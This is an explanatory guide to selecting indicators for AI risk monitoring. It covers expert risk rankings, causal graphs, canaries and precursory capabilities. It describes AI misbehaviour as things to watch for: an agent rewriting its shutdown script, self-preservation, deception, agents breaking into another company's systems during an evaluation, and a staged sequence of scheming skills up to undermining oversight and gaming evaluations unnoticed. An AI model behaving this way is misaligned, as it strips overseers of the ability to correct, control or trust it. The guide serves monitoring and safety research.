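# Choosing and Ranking Indicators for AI Risk Monitoring

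## What AI risk monitoring tracks and why it must choose

AI risk monitoring is the regular collection of evidence about harm that artificial intelligence systems cause or might cause, so that governments, companies and researchers can respond in time. The evidence includes news stories about accidents, tests of what new models can do, and the safety policies that AI companies publish. Nobody can follow all of it, so anyone who sets up a monitoring system has to decide early what to leave out.

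Suppose two analysts at a public agency have a combined sixty hours a month to keep indicators current. Each indicator takes about twelve hours, because someone has to find the new figures, check them and record what changed, so the analysts can maintain five. Colleagues and outside experts have proposed forty, from scores on hacking tests to counts of fraud complaints. Keeping all forty current would take 480 hours a month, the full-time work of three people. There are 658,008 ways to choose five indicators from forty, too many for the analysts to compare every possible set. They need a procedure for ranking the proposals, and reasons they can give to colleagues whose proposals are not chosen.

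### The basic terms

People in the field use several of these words loosely, and some of the differences matter later. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | An observable quantity or event that a team defines in advance and tracks because it bears on a risk | An AI agent tampers with the script meant to shut it down |
| Indication | A documented case in which someone has actually observed an indicator | A test log in which an agent did rewrite its shutdown script |
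| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it | A chatbot's wrong dosage advice puts a patient in hospital |
| Near miss | An incident that could have caused harm but did not | An engineer stops an agent's command seconds before it deletes patient records |
| Capability jump | A rise in what AI systems can do that is larger than the earlier trend predicted | The trend points to 40% on a hacking test and the new model scores 70% |
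| Leading indicator | An indicator that changes before the harm | Success rate of models at finding flaws in software |
| Lagging indicator | An indicator that changes with the harm or after it | Number of AI-assisted break-ins that companies reported last quarter |
| Threshold | A value, fixed in advance, at which a stated review or action follows | At 50% on the hacking test, the team commissions an outside review |
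| Dashboard | A display of the current indicator values with their dates and sources | A web page with the latest hacking score and last quarter's break-ins |

A candidate indicator is a proposed indicator that nobody has yet chosen to track. The agency in the example has forty candidates but can track only five.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the term "key risk indicators" for measurements of an AI system's behaviour that serve as evidence about quantities nobody can observe directly, such as how often a certain kind of attack will succeed. Inferring the risk from the measurement requires a separate argument, which can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate.

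The distinction between indicator and indication comes from intelligence work. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply a method that intelligence agencies use to detect and warn of threats to loss of control, a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. They propose seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. They also hold that indications of all seven already exist, in controlled experiments, academic research or products in use. If so, a checklist that records only whether each indicator has been observed can no longer show change. Monitoring teams can still detect change in the number, setting and seriousness of the indications, which are roughly what the framework's warning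 levels use.

Existing definitions of "incident" differ on whether potential harm counts or only actual harm, as *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains. After over 18 months of expert discussion, the OECD, an intergovernmental body, settled on a narrow definition, in which an AI incident leads to harm and an "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. In the wider sense used in the table, a near miss is also an incident. Counts from sources that use different definitions therefore can't be meaningfully added, even if both are labelled "AI incidents". Near misses should have their own column in any case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats near-miss reporting as one of the main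 questions to settle when designing such a system for AI.

Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the harm it is used to track. Reports of AI-written phishing emails come after the fraud they describe, but they may come before a larger attack that begins with a stolen password.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to run "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". The threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the company next runs its tests. It therefore has to be below the dangerous level by at least as much as a model might gain between two rounds of testing. The same assessment gives the company only half marks for tracking risk, because its framework tracks little besides capabilities.

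### Who monitors AI, and for whom

Several organisations already run systems of this kind, and they watch rather different things.

Incident monitors record events. The OECD runs one for policymakers. It draws on international news outlets and uses language models to sort the stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

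Capability trackers measure what AI systems can do and what goes into building them. The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Epoch AI, also a research organisation, keeps a public database of the computing power, electricity and money that go into training. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count both among the few suppliers of data for officials and forecasters who need to know where AI is heading.

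Some platforms put many models through the same tests. Concordia AI, an organisation in China, does this for models from 15 developers and publishes the results for policymakers, researchers and the developers themselves. The group EuroSafeAI runs a similar platform for non-technical readers, the Systemic Risk Index. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes how the index grades 18 models on 19 public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

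Company scorecards grade firms on their conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine companies for both specialists and the general public. Finally, warning frameworks combine scattered signs into one judgement about how close a danger is. One example is the loss-of-control framework by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank that writes for policymakers and industry.

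None of these systems can replace another. A company may earn a decent grade for its policies in the same month that its model appears in an incident database, and both entries can be correct. The agency's forty proposals will come from all five kinds of system, so part of its difficulty is comparing indicators that have no common unit.

### Why nobody can track everything

Staff time is the most obvious limit, and specialists face it too. Sarma and colleagues describe the work of METR, Epoch AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and others on measuring capabilities as fragmented and under-resourced for the pace of new models. Tests also cost money, and Emmerson and colleagues say the cost of evaluation limits what their dashboard covers, so some harms may be weakly represented or missing.

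AI already does some of the upkeep, which shortens the twelve hours per indicator, but people still have to check what it collects. The OECD monitor, for example, takes its events from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. On the same page, the monitor's description gives its yield as both around 10 incidents or hazards a day and an average of 30. An analyst who wanted to use the count as an indicator would first have to find out which figure was right, or whether they are counts of different things.

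A second limit is that AI companies hold much of the best data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and five of the nine companies answered. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI systems speed up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, but companies keep most of the figures that would show it internal (how many experiments AI agents run, how much of the code they write, how they fail). A single company has little reason to publish these figures if its competitors don't. The agency can track what is available and risk monitoring the wrong thing, or it can give one of its five places to an indicator with patchy data and spend effort asking for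 more.

Readers can also absorb only so much information. Emmerson and colleagues let 21 people explore their dashboard freely and then asked how well they had understood it. Twenty reported understanding what the score represents, but only ten reported understanding what it does not represent. This was a small convenience sample, and participants rated their own understanding instead of being tested. Even so, the gap is worrying. These readers saw a single score in four categories, and a busy official would have much more to understand on a page of forty indicators, each with its own exceptions.

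False alarms are the limit that extra money does least to remove. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that each indicator has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold in a month when nothing in the world has changed, through noise in the data or a change in how a source counts. Five indicators then produce 0.25 false alarms a month on average, or three a year. Forty produce two a month, or 24 a year. If the chance crossings are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a given month is

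- for five indicators, 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%
- for forty indicators, 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

Real indicators are not independent, since one unusual model can raise ten test scores at once. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer months, but the expected yearly total is still 24. A team that gets a false alarm every other week will stop responding to alarms. It could raise every threshold until the false alarms stopped, but then it would also detect real problems later.

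### The evidence dilemma

Deciding what to track depends on how much evidence policymakers need before they act. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act early on limited evidence, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to the danger.

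The same report's dates illustrate the delay. It covered evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026, concluding that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By August, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was writing in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) about OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation. The company contained the intrusion, so the February conclusion may well still hold under the report's strict definition of loss of control, which requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control. But an official who had only the February report would not have known about the intrusion.

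The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, which gives its three authors' views and not the organisation's, identifies two separate reasons why the evidence is limited. The first is the evaluation gap, meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what it will do in use. The second is that the industry knows things policymakers don't. Access to company data would help with the second problem but do little for the first, because the companies' own tests have the same gap.

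The case for acting early rests on the stakes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think that if the worst loss-of-control scenario had even a 5% probability, it should be a security priority, though they do not offer 5% as an estimate. The former agency head notes that engineers had warned about the seals on the Challenger space shuttle, and that analysts had predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the defences at Fukushima. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, since people remember the warnings because disaster followed. Judging how reliable such warnings are would also require counting similar warnings that nothing followed. The article does not count those, though it grants that not every warning deserves drastic action.

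On the other side, Sarma and colleagues list the harms of excessive caution: compliance burdens that favour large incumbents over start-ups, obstacles to open-source work, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that never begins. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, while an argument from catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. They therefore prefer measures that are useful however fast AI develops, and they include the capacity to evaluate systems and track trends among these. RAND does some of this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and language models drafted most of the study's text, with researchers directing and checking it. The argument still seems sound, because a monitoring team costs little compared with a badly designed law and is easier to disband than the law is to repeal.

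The OECD post describes a more sceptical idea from a guide for policymakers supported by the Montreal institute Mila. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, governments could put less effort into prediction and more into resilience, by reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm spreads. This is a fair warning against expecting forecasts from a dashboard. Governments still need monitoring, though, because the guide also recommends that they stay able to adapt as knowledge grows, which requires someone to notice when it does.

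Monitoring can help with the dilemma only modestly. It lets people decide in advance, when no alarming story is in the news, which observations would justify which responses. A weak sign might trigger a review that takes a few days' work, while a burdensome restriction would have to wait for stronger evidence. This depends on choosing indicators that change early enough to allow a response and whose changes reflect real changes in risk.

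The agency with forty proposals works in a fixed order. Its team first decides which risks it has to cover and lists candidate indicators for each. It then checks the quality of the data behind each candidate, scores the candidates, and combines the experts' judgements with any existing measurements. Finally, it builds the record of the five indicators it has chosen and sets the values at which somebody must raise an alert.

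## Deciding which risks the indicators must cover

The agency's forty proposals concern risks ranging from fraud to loss of control, so the team has to decide which risks its five indicators must cover before it compares the proposals. It can start from the ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts judged how much harm each of 24 risks might do over the next five years, with and without extra efforts to prevent it.

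The 24 risks come from an MIT catalogue that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. Some are harms, such as fraud or loss of privacy, and others are conditions that make several harms more likely, such as competition between AI developers.

### What the experts did in each round

The researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. Anonymity makes participants less likely to defer to a famous colleague. Repeating the questions also removes disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

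Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions to qualify. They then said which risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

In the first round, in September 2025, each expert read the definition of a risk and divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The experts could also write down their reasons.

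Each level had written anchors in ten areas of harm. Three of the areas look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
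| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

In October the expert saw histograms of the panel's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could change her answers. In November she saw the October results and could change her answers again. One published example of this feedback concerns AI systems that pursue goals of their own. It opens with an AI-generated summary, in which some experts expect sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030 and others deny that AI systems have goals at all. The full comments follow, so a reader could check the summary against them.

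The form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but makes unchanged ratings hard to interpret. The person may have considered the comments and rejected them, or may have been tired and clicked through. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

The researchers then averaged the experts' distributions. Suppose three experts rate one risk, with illustrative numbers:

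| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 15% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 3.30 |
| Expert B | 10% | 30% | 40% | 18% | 2% | 2.72 |
| Expert C | 0% | 5% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 4.05 |
| Panel mean | 5% | 16.7% | 35% | 24.3% | 19% | 3.36 |

Mean severity is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. For Expert A this is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.30. None of the three experts gave the panel's figure of 19%, and Expert C's estimate accounts for 13.3 of the 19 percentage points. This matters for the real figures too, because Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

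### What the panel concluded

Five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new panels at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the average varies.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | The same with pragmatic mitigations |
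|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks by people using AI.

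The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm under business as usual. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, it rated every risk as less severe, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but still put the probability of catastrophic harm above 10% for five risks and no lower than 5% for the rest. Three of the five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

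The two scenarios therefore produce different lists. Competitive dynamics ties for first place under business as usual but drops off the list with mitigations, while environmental harm and unemployment join it. The risks a team covers would therefore depend on whether it expects governments to act. The drop is only weak evidence that competition between developers is easy to restrain, because risks with high starting values could fall further and the scenario's short description left each expert to imagine their own package of policies.

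### How much weight the ranking can bear

The survey's researchers describe its values as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, so nobody has shown that events the panel rates at 10% happen about one time in ten. They use 10% only as a reference line for comparing risks, and they warn that small changes in the anchors could move individual risks across it. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* goes further than they do by crediting the survey with putting hard numbers behind researchers' warnings.

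The anchors give good reason to take that warning seriously. In the pilot version, catastrophic financial loss began at $10 billion. The researchers raised the bound to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they didn't raise the top of the "severe" level, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level. One expert on discrimination wrote that it would be hard to keep the damage below $20 billion a year even with pragmatic mitigations. Over five years this adds up to $100 billion, the bottom of the catastrophic level, but a single year's loss of $20 billion falls into the gap between levels.

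The severity levels are also inconsistent across kinds of harm. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both count as catastrophic, which equates each death with a loss of $100,000. Most people would think the deaths far worse. Election interference counts as minor, the same level as a loss of at most $1 million. A risk's rank therefore depends partly on which kind of harm the experts had in mind when they rated it.

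The order within the top five is also fragile. Only 0.05 points of mean severity separate first place from fifth, and all five intervals for catastrophic harm overlap. Overlap alone does not make two risks indistinguishable, and a rough calculation helps here. If the raters of two risks were separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared half-widths:

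- dangerous capabilities against power centralisation: a difference of 3.5 points, give or take 7.9
- dangerous capabilities against false information: a difference of 8.7 points, give or take 6.6

The panel probably considers dangerous capabilities more likely to end in catastrophe than false information, but the data don't show whether it considers them more likely to do so than power centralisation. The margins are approximate because some experts rated both risks being compared. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from which experts took part, not the possibility that the whole field is too worried or too relaxed.

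The experts' ratings may overstate the risks. Of the 826 direct invitations and referrals for which the researchers could track responses, 163 led to a completed survey, and people could also nominate themselves. Those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than colleagues who ignore it. Respondents rated severity only in their own specialities, and people often specialise in a danger because they think it is grave. The figure for environmental harm comes from 34 such specialists. The researchers acknowledge these problems, and also that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The ratings could also be too low, because the panel finished in November 2025, before the intrusion by OpenAI's agents the following summer, and some experts might now rate the risks higher.

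The panel did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, and adding the percentages would not give that chance because one event could count under several headings. For example, a disease that somebody designed with AI would fit both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The agency can look for risks that rank highly across different ways of asking the experts. Besides rating severity in their own fields, all 272 experts could pick three risks from the full list as their greatest concerns. The most frequent choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation appear in this top five, in the top five by severity, and among the five risks that stay above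 10% with mitigations. Nine risks appear on at least one of the three lists. Because the same panel produced all three, comparing them checks the effect of question wording but not the experts' judgment. The comparison still gives the team a defensible core of three risks and six more to consider, which is about as precise as the data allow.

The core also offsets the influence of news coverage on which risks an agency monitors. According to TechTarget, policymakers respond quickly to cybersecurity and national security risks and much less urgently to concentration of power. The core includes power centralisation, which an agency that followed the headlines would probably have left out.

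### Why ranked risks are not ranked indicators

Finding one indicator for each of the top five risks may not work, because some grave risks have no sign that anyone can measure in time. It could also leave out lesser risks with an early sign that is inexpensive to measure.

Power centralisation is hard to monitor. Market shares and the ownership of computing power are measurable, but they change slowly, and a high share may come from a popular product or from a dangerous degree of control. Fraud is outside the top five on all three lists, but banks and consumer agencies already count complaints, and a rise in phishing can be an early sign of a larger attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the best measure of power centralisation takes 20 hours a month to maintain and changes noticeably every second year, while a fraud count takes four hours a month and changes monthly. In a year, the agency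 would spend 240 hours on power centralisation and perhaps learn nothing, compared with 48 hours for twelve readings on fraud. This doesn't make fraud the graver risk, but the team might do better to commission a yearly outside review of power centralisation and use its monthly hours elsewhere.

The problem is likely to be common among the top-ranked risks. Saeri and colleagues name misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation among the risks that have no historical frequencies to anchor an estimate, whereas cybercrime has a record. The lack of past events makes experts disagree about the first three risks and also leaves a monitoring team with little to count.

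Risks and indicators also do not match one to one. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary chatbots, and no single indicator could measure both. But a hacking test is relevant to both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, so one of the agency's five indicators can cover two risks.

The ranking is therefore most useful as a list of risks the indicators must cover. For each risk, the team either names an indicator or records why it has none. To find candidate indicators, the team has to trace how each risk would lead to harm, usually with a causal graph. It then rates the candidates on qualities such as cost and timeliness, which the Delphi panel did not consider.

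### Starting from vulnerability instead

The OECD post presenting the Mila-supported *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026) separates risk, where people can estimate how likely and how severe an event is, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate at least one of the two. It gives the example of cyberattacks, where we may know that AI systems help with certain hacking tasks but still be unable to say how much more frequent or damaging attacks will become across an economy. On this view, the panel's 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is unreliable even as an average of dozens of opinions, because nobody can yet make such an estimate reliably.

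A monitoring team that accepted the guide's case for resilience would prefer indicators about society to indicators about AI systems. The contrast might look like this, with invented examples:

| Risk | Indicator of the danger | Indicator of vulnerability | Indicator of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Models' success rate on hacking tests | Share of hospitals that take over 30 days to repair known software flaws | Number of hospitals that depend on one software supplier |
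| Fraud | Number of scam messages written with AI | Share of banks that accept a voice as proof of identity | Hours between a first complaint and a freeze on the payments |
| Failures of AI systems | Error rate in tests before release | Share of public services whose staff could not do the work by hand | Number of services that use the same model |

Some data on vulnerability exist. According to the OECD post, the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. This is a crude measure of vulnerability because a firm that drafts newsletters with AI counts the same as one that lets AI approve loans. Saeri and colleagues divide vulnerability into exposure (how much an actor interacts with AI or depends on it) and sensitivity (how badly the actor would suffer if the harm occurred). The adoption rate measures only part of exposure.

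The Delphi study partly supports the guide. Its experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors and seven groups of actors, and ranked information, finance and national security highest among the sectors, and AI users and the affected public highest among the groups. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI enters important decisions. One good measure of dependence on AI could therefore help monitor several risks. The researchers also think that disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, so better data could settle it. But the experts agreed mostly about extreme cases. They reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable", where an agency would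 most need help choosing.

Indicators of vulnerability have two practical advantages. Governments can often collect them from their own hospitals and regulators without asking AI companies for confidential figures. Reducing the vulnerabilities they measure is also useful even if forecasts about AI prove wrong. For example, a hospital benefits from repairing its software quickly in any case.

Resilience indicators don't show when the agency should act. The share of services without a manual fallback, for example, helps estimate how bad a failure would be, but not whether one is coming. Choosing these indicators still requires prediction. A society has far more weak points than anyone could list, so an agency that watches hospital software instead of food supplies is already assuming something about which dangers are likely. Resilience also helps least against loss of control in the strict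 sense.

The guide's case for doubt is strongest for exact probabilities, which the agency doesn't need yet. The agency only has to sort risks into rough groups to draw up a coverage list, and the Delphi results are probably good enough for that. The guide is more relevant to how the team fills its five places. One could go to a measure of dependence that serves several risks, such as the share of essential services without a manual fallback, and the other four to signs of the dangers themselves. Power centralisation stays on the coverage list, for now with a note that the team has found no monthly indicator for it.

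## Turning a risk into a list of candidate indicators

The coverage list names risks, which nobody can observe directly. An analyst monitoring "loss of control" has nothing to measure until someone works out what would have to happen first, or what people would see as it began. Researchers have tried mapping the advances that lead to a harm, breaking a dangerous ability down into the simpler skills it requires, and listing the behaviour that would show that a system is slipping out of control.

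### Canaries and causal graphs

Coal miners once used canaries as an early warning of bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, borrow the word for advances in AI that open the way to many others. They thought earlier work had left a gap. Surveys asked experts when machines would reach some distant goal, which told nobody what to look at now. Projects that tracked AI progress measured plenty of things but had no systematic way of deciding which ones mattered. Their own method has three steps:

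1. Experts list milestones on the way to a chosen event. The organisers ask people only about what they know at first hand, so machine-learning researchers describe where their methods fail, and psychologists describe the human abilities they find missing in machines. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone.
2. The experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which each milestone is a point (a node) and arrows show influence. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A stricter group can reserve arrows for cases where B is impossible without A. The experts either draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion or draw one together, voting if they can't agree.
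3. They pick the canaries. These are nodes with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks, meaning single nodes that block the way to an important later milestone. The group has to decide for itself how many arrows count as many.

The fuller of their two illustrations concerns high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts, from computer science to neuroscience, about what was stopping machine learning from getting there. Their answers came to 34 limitations, among them common sense, causal reasoning and grammar. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and arrived at three candidate canaries:

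- representations that split an input into separate parts, which the system can label and reuse
- flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, find it again and use it in new settings
- positing unobservables, such as the intentions of a person in a picture

The paper explains one arrow into flexible memory and five out of it. The incoming arrow is from compact representations, because raw input is too bulky to store. The outgoing arrows go to reinterpreting old information, learning from changing data, learning continually, reasoning by analogy, and acting in settings where rewards arrive long after the action. Each of these five abilities requires a system to retrieve something it stored earlier, and usually to alter it.

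The argument is plausible, but flexible memory is not yet an indicator because nobody can look up its current value. Language models now write grammatical prose and solve mathematical problems, and on this map both abilities depend on those reusable representations. But it would be hard to say when machines acquired them, or to show that machines have them in the sense the experts meant. A monitoring team would have to add a fourth step, which is to attach a test to every node it wants to follow.

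A narrower event makes this easier. In their other illustration, on the manipulation of voters, the organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns about what limits them. If the campaigners said that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot, language experts could map what would make bots more convincing. Progress in detecting the emotional tone of a text might then emerge as a canary, which researchers can test for. The example is hypothetical, and nobody held these interviews.

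Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge the method's limits. They call their map far from definitive because they drew it without the group of experts that the method requires. A poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several, and a newly discovered arrow can turn an ordinary node into a canary. The graph contains no dates, and the method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows, although some canaries could lead to very rapid progress. A good map of what AI lacks might also speed up the research it is used to monitor.

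They still think an uncertain map is better than none, because without one officials would realistically rely on each scholar's private guesses. That seems right, if only because colleagues can criticise a map that is written down. They would also set a low bar for calling something a canary, because they think a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. A low bar suits a list of candidates, which is easy to lengthen, but not the choice of what fills the agency's five places.

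### A worked example

Suppose a group of experts maps telephone fraud for the agency. The graph is illustrative and much smaller than a real one would be.

| Node | Milestone | Arrows to | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Models hold a live phone conversation without noticeable delay | C, D, E | 3 |
| B | Models imitate a voice from a short recording | D | 1 |
| C | Models keep a stranger talking for ten minutes | F | 1 |
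| D | Models pass for a member of the victim's family | F | 1 |
| E | One criminal can approach a thousand victims at once | F | 1 |
| F | AI-run telephone fraud on a mass scale | none | 0 |

The experts reason that a model that pauses for three seconds before every answer can't hold a stranger's attention, fool a mother or replace the criminals who would otherwise make the calls. A therefore has three outgoing arrows, and the experts choose it as the canary. E is arguably a bottleneck, because mass fraud requires reaching many people, but it would happen only shortly before the harm. The experts' indicator for A is the median delay before a model replies, which they will measure every quarter on the same twenty test calls.

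Now suppose criminals find that instead of making live calls, they can send recorded messages in which a cloned voice asks for money. This requires B but not A, and software has long been able to send messages in bulk, so the arrows from A to D and from A to E were both wrong. Removing them leaves A with one outgoing arrow, no more than B has. The team could measure the delay on its test calls every quarter and see no change while the fraud spread, because B was the milestone to watch.

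Both errors came from the same assumption, that fraud needs a conversation. The number of arrows leaving a node can therefore exaggerate the evidence for choosing it. Before choosing a canary, a team should ask which assumption, if false, would remove the most arrows.

A missing path is harder to notice. An AI agent might use stolen passwords to empty bank accounts without speaking to anyone, which none of the six nodes would cover. Checking the existing arrows would not reveal the gap. The best protection is probably an indicator that does not depend on the route, such as the total fraud losses that banks report. This is a lagging indicator, so it would reveal the gap only after the first victims had lost their money.

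Hazard analysis can uncover some missing paths earlier. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries that models a whole system, including the organisations that run it, and looks for dangers in how the parts interact. In the fraud example, the analysis might find that a bank's phone staff accept a familiar voice as proof of identity because they assume another department checks large transfers. Experts asked only for milestones in AI would be unlikely to mention this.

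The graph also doesn't show how much a forecaster should raise the estimated probability of F once models reach A. Forecasters can estimate this with a conditional tree, in which they attach probabilities to the branches.

### Precursory capabilities

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research start from a dangerous ability and work backwards, identifying what a system must be able to do to reach each stage. They call these required abilities precursory capabilities, and adapt the idea from the event trees that engineers use to describe possible accidents at nuclear power plants.

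Pistillo and Stix use the comparison of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief has to know how to open locks, which requires skill with tools and a knowledge of lock mechanisms. Those in turn require being able to see or feel the vault and hold a tool. Plenty of honest people can hold a tool, so that ability is almost no evidence of burglary, but skill at opening locks is somewhat stronger evidence. Pistillo and Stix therefore arrange the skills in zones from distant to close. The last zone borders on a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

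They illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In condensed form, the sequence from distant to close is:

1. reasoning about itself, and achieving goals
2. reasoning about oversight, and about how others can affect it
3. reasoning about hiding its goals and undermining oversight
4. achieving goals covertly, and hiding its goals or abilities in tests
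5. doing the same under strong oversight, and gaming evaluations unnoticed

They offer the sequence as an example, not a complete description, and recommend that later work turn it into a network with arrows between individual skills.

If a dangerous ability really does require a skill, a system that lacks the skill can't have the ability. The presence of the skill is much weaker evidence that a system is dangerous. Current AI agents can plainly achieve goals, for example, so tracking that precursor no longer gives any warning. A team using this method should identify the precursors that models still lack and track the one closest to the dangerous ability.

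AI companies had already made partial lists of this kind. Pistillo and Stix found that Anthropic named eight simpler steps towards dangerous autonomy, OpenAI seven and Google DeepMind two. All three lists included acquiring resources and some form of replication, so a monitoring team could reasonably start with those. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, wants standards bodies to agree on one list for the whole industry. He points to thresholds such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Outsiders could more easily check a shared list of specific skills, if someone can test for those skills reliably.

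*Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (Apollo Research, 2025) examines whether the organisation's tests of two precursors to scheming would have predicted the results of its later tests of scheming itself. Apollo built the precursor tests in May 2024, one for reasoning about oneself and one for reasoning about what others know. It published the scheming tests in December 2024. To compare the scores, Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each test.

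The researchers found that the tests had low to medium predictive power, depending on the analysis, and judged this clearly insufficient where the stakes are high. The easy versions of the tests were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading. The researchers also tried pairs of alarm thresholds, one for the precursor and one for scheming. Many pairs produced misses, in which a model passed the scheming threshold without first setting off the precursor alarm. When a pair produced few misses, it was often only because the scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it.

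The researchers blame the design of the hard precursor tests. Solving them often took one unexpected insight, so even very capable models scored zero. The precursor scores also correlated strongly with general ability (r = 0.82), while the scheming scores correlated with it more weakly (r = 0.41, not statistically significant). The precursor tests may therefore have measured mainly general ability.

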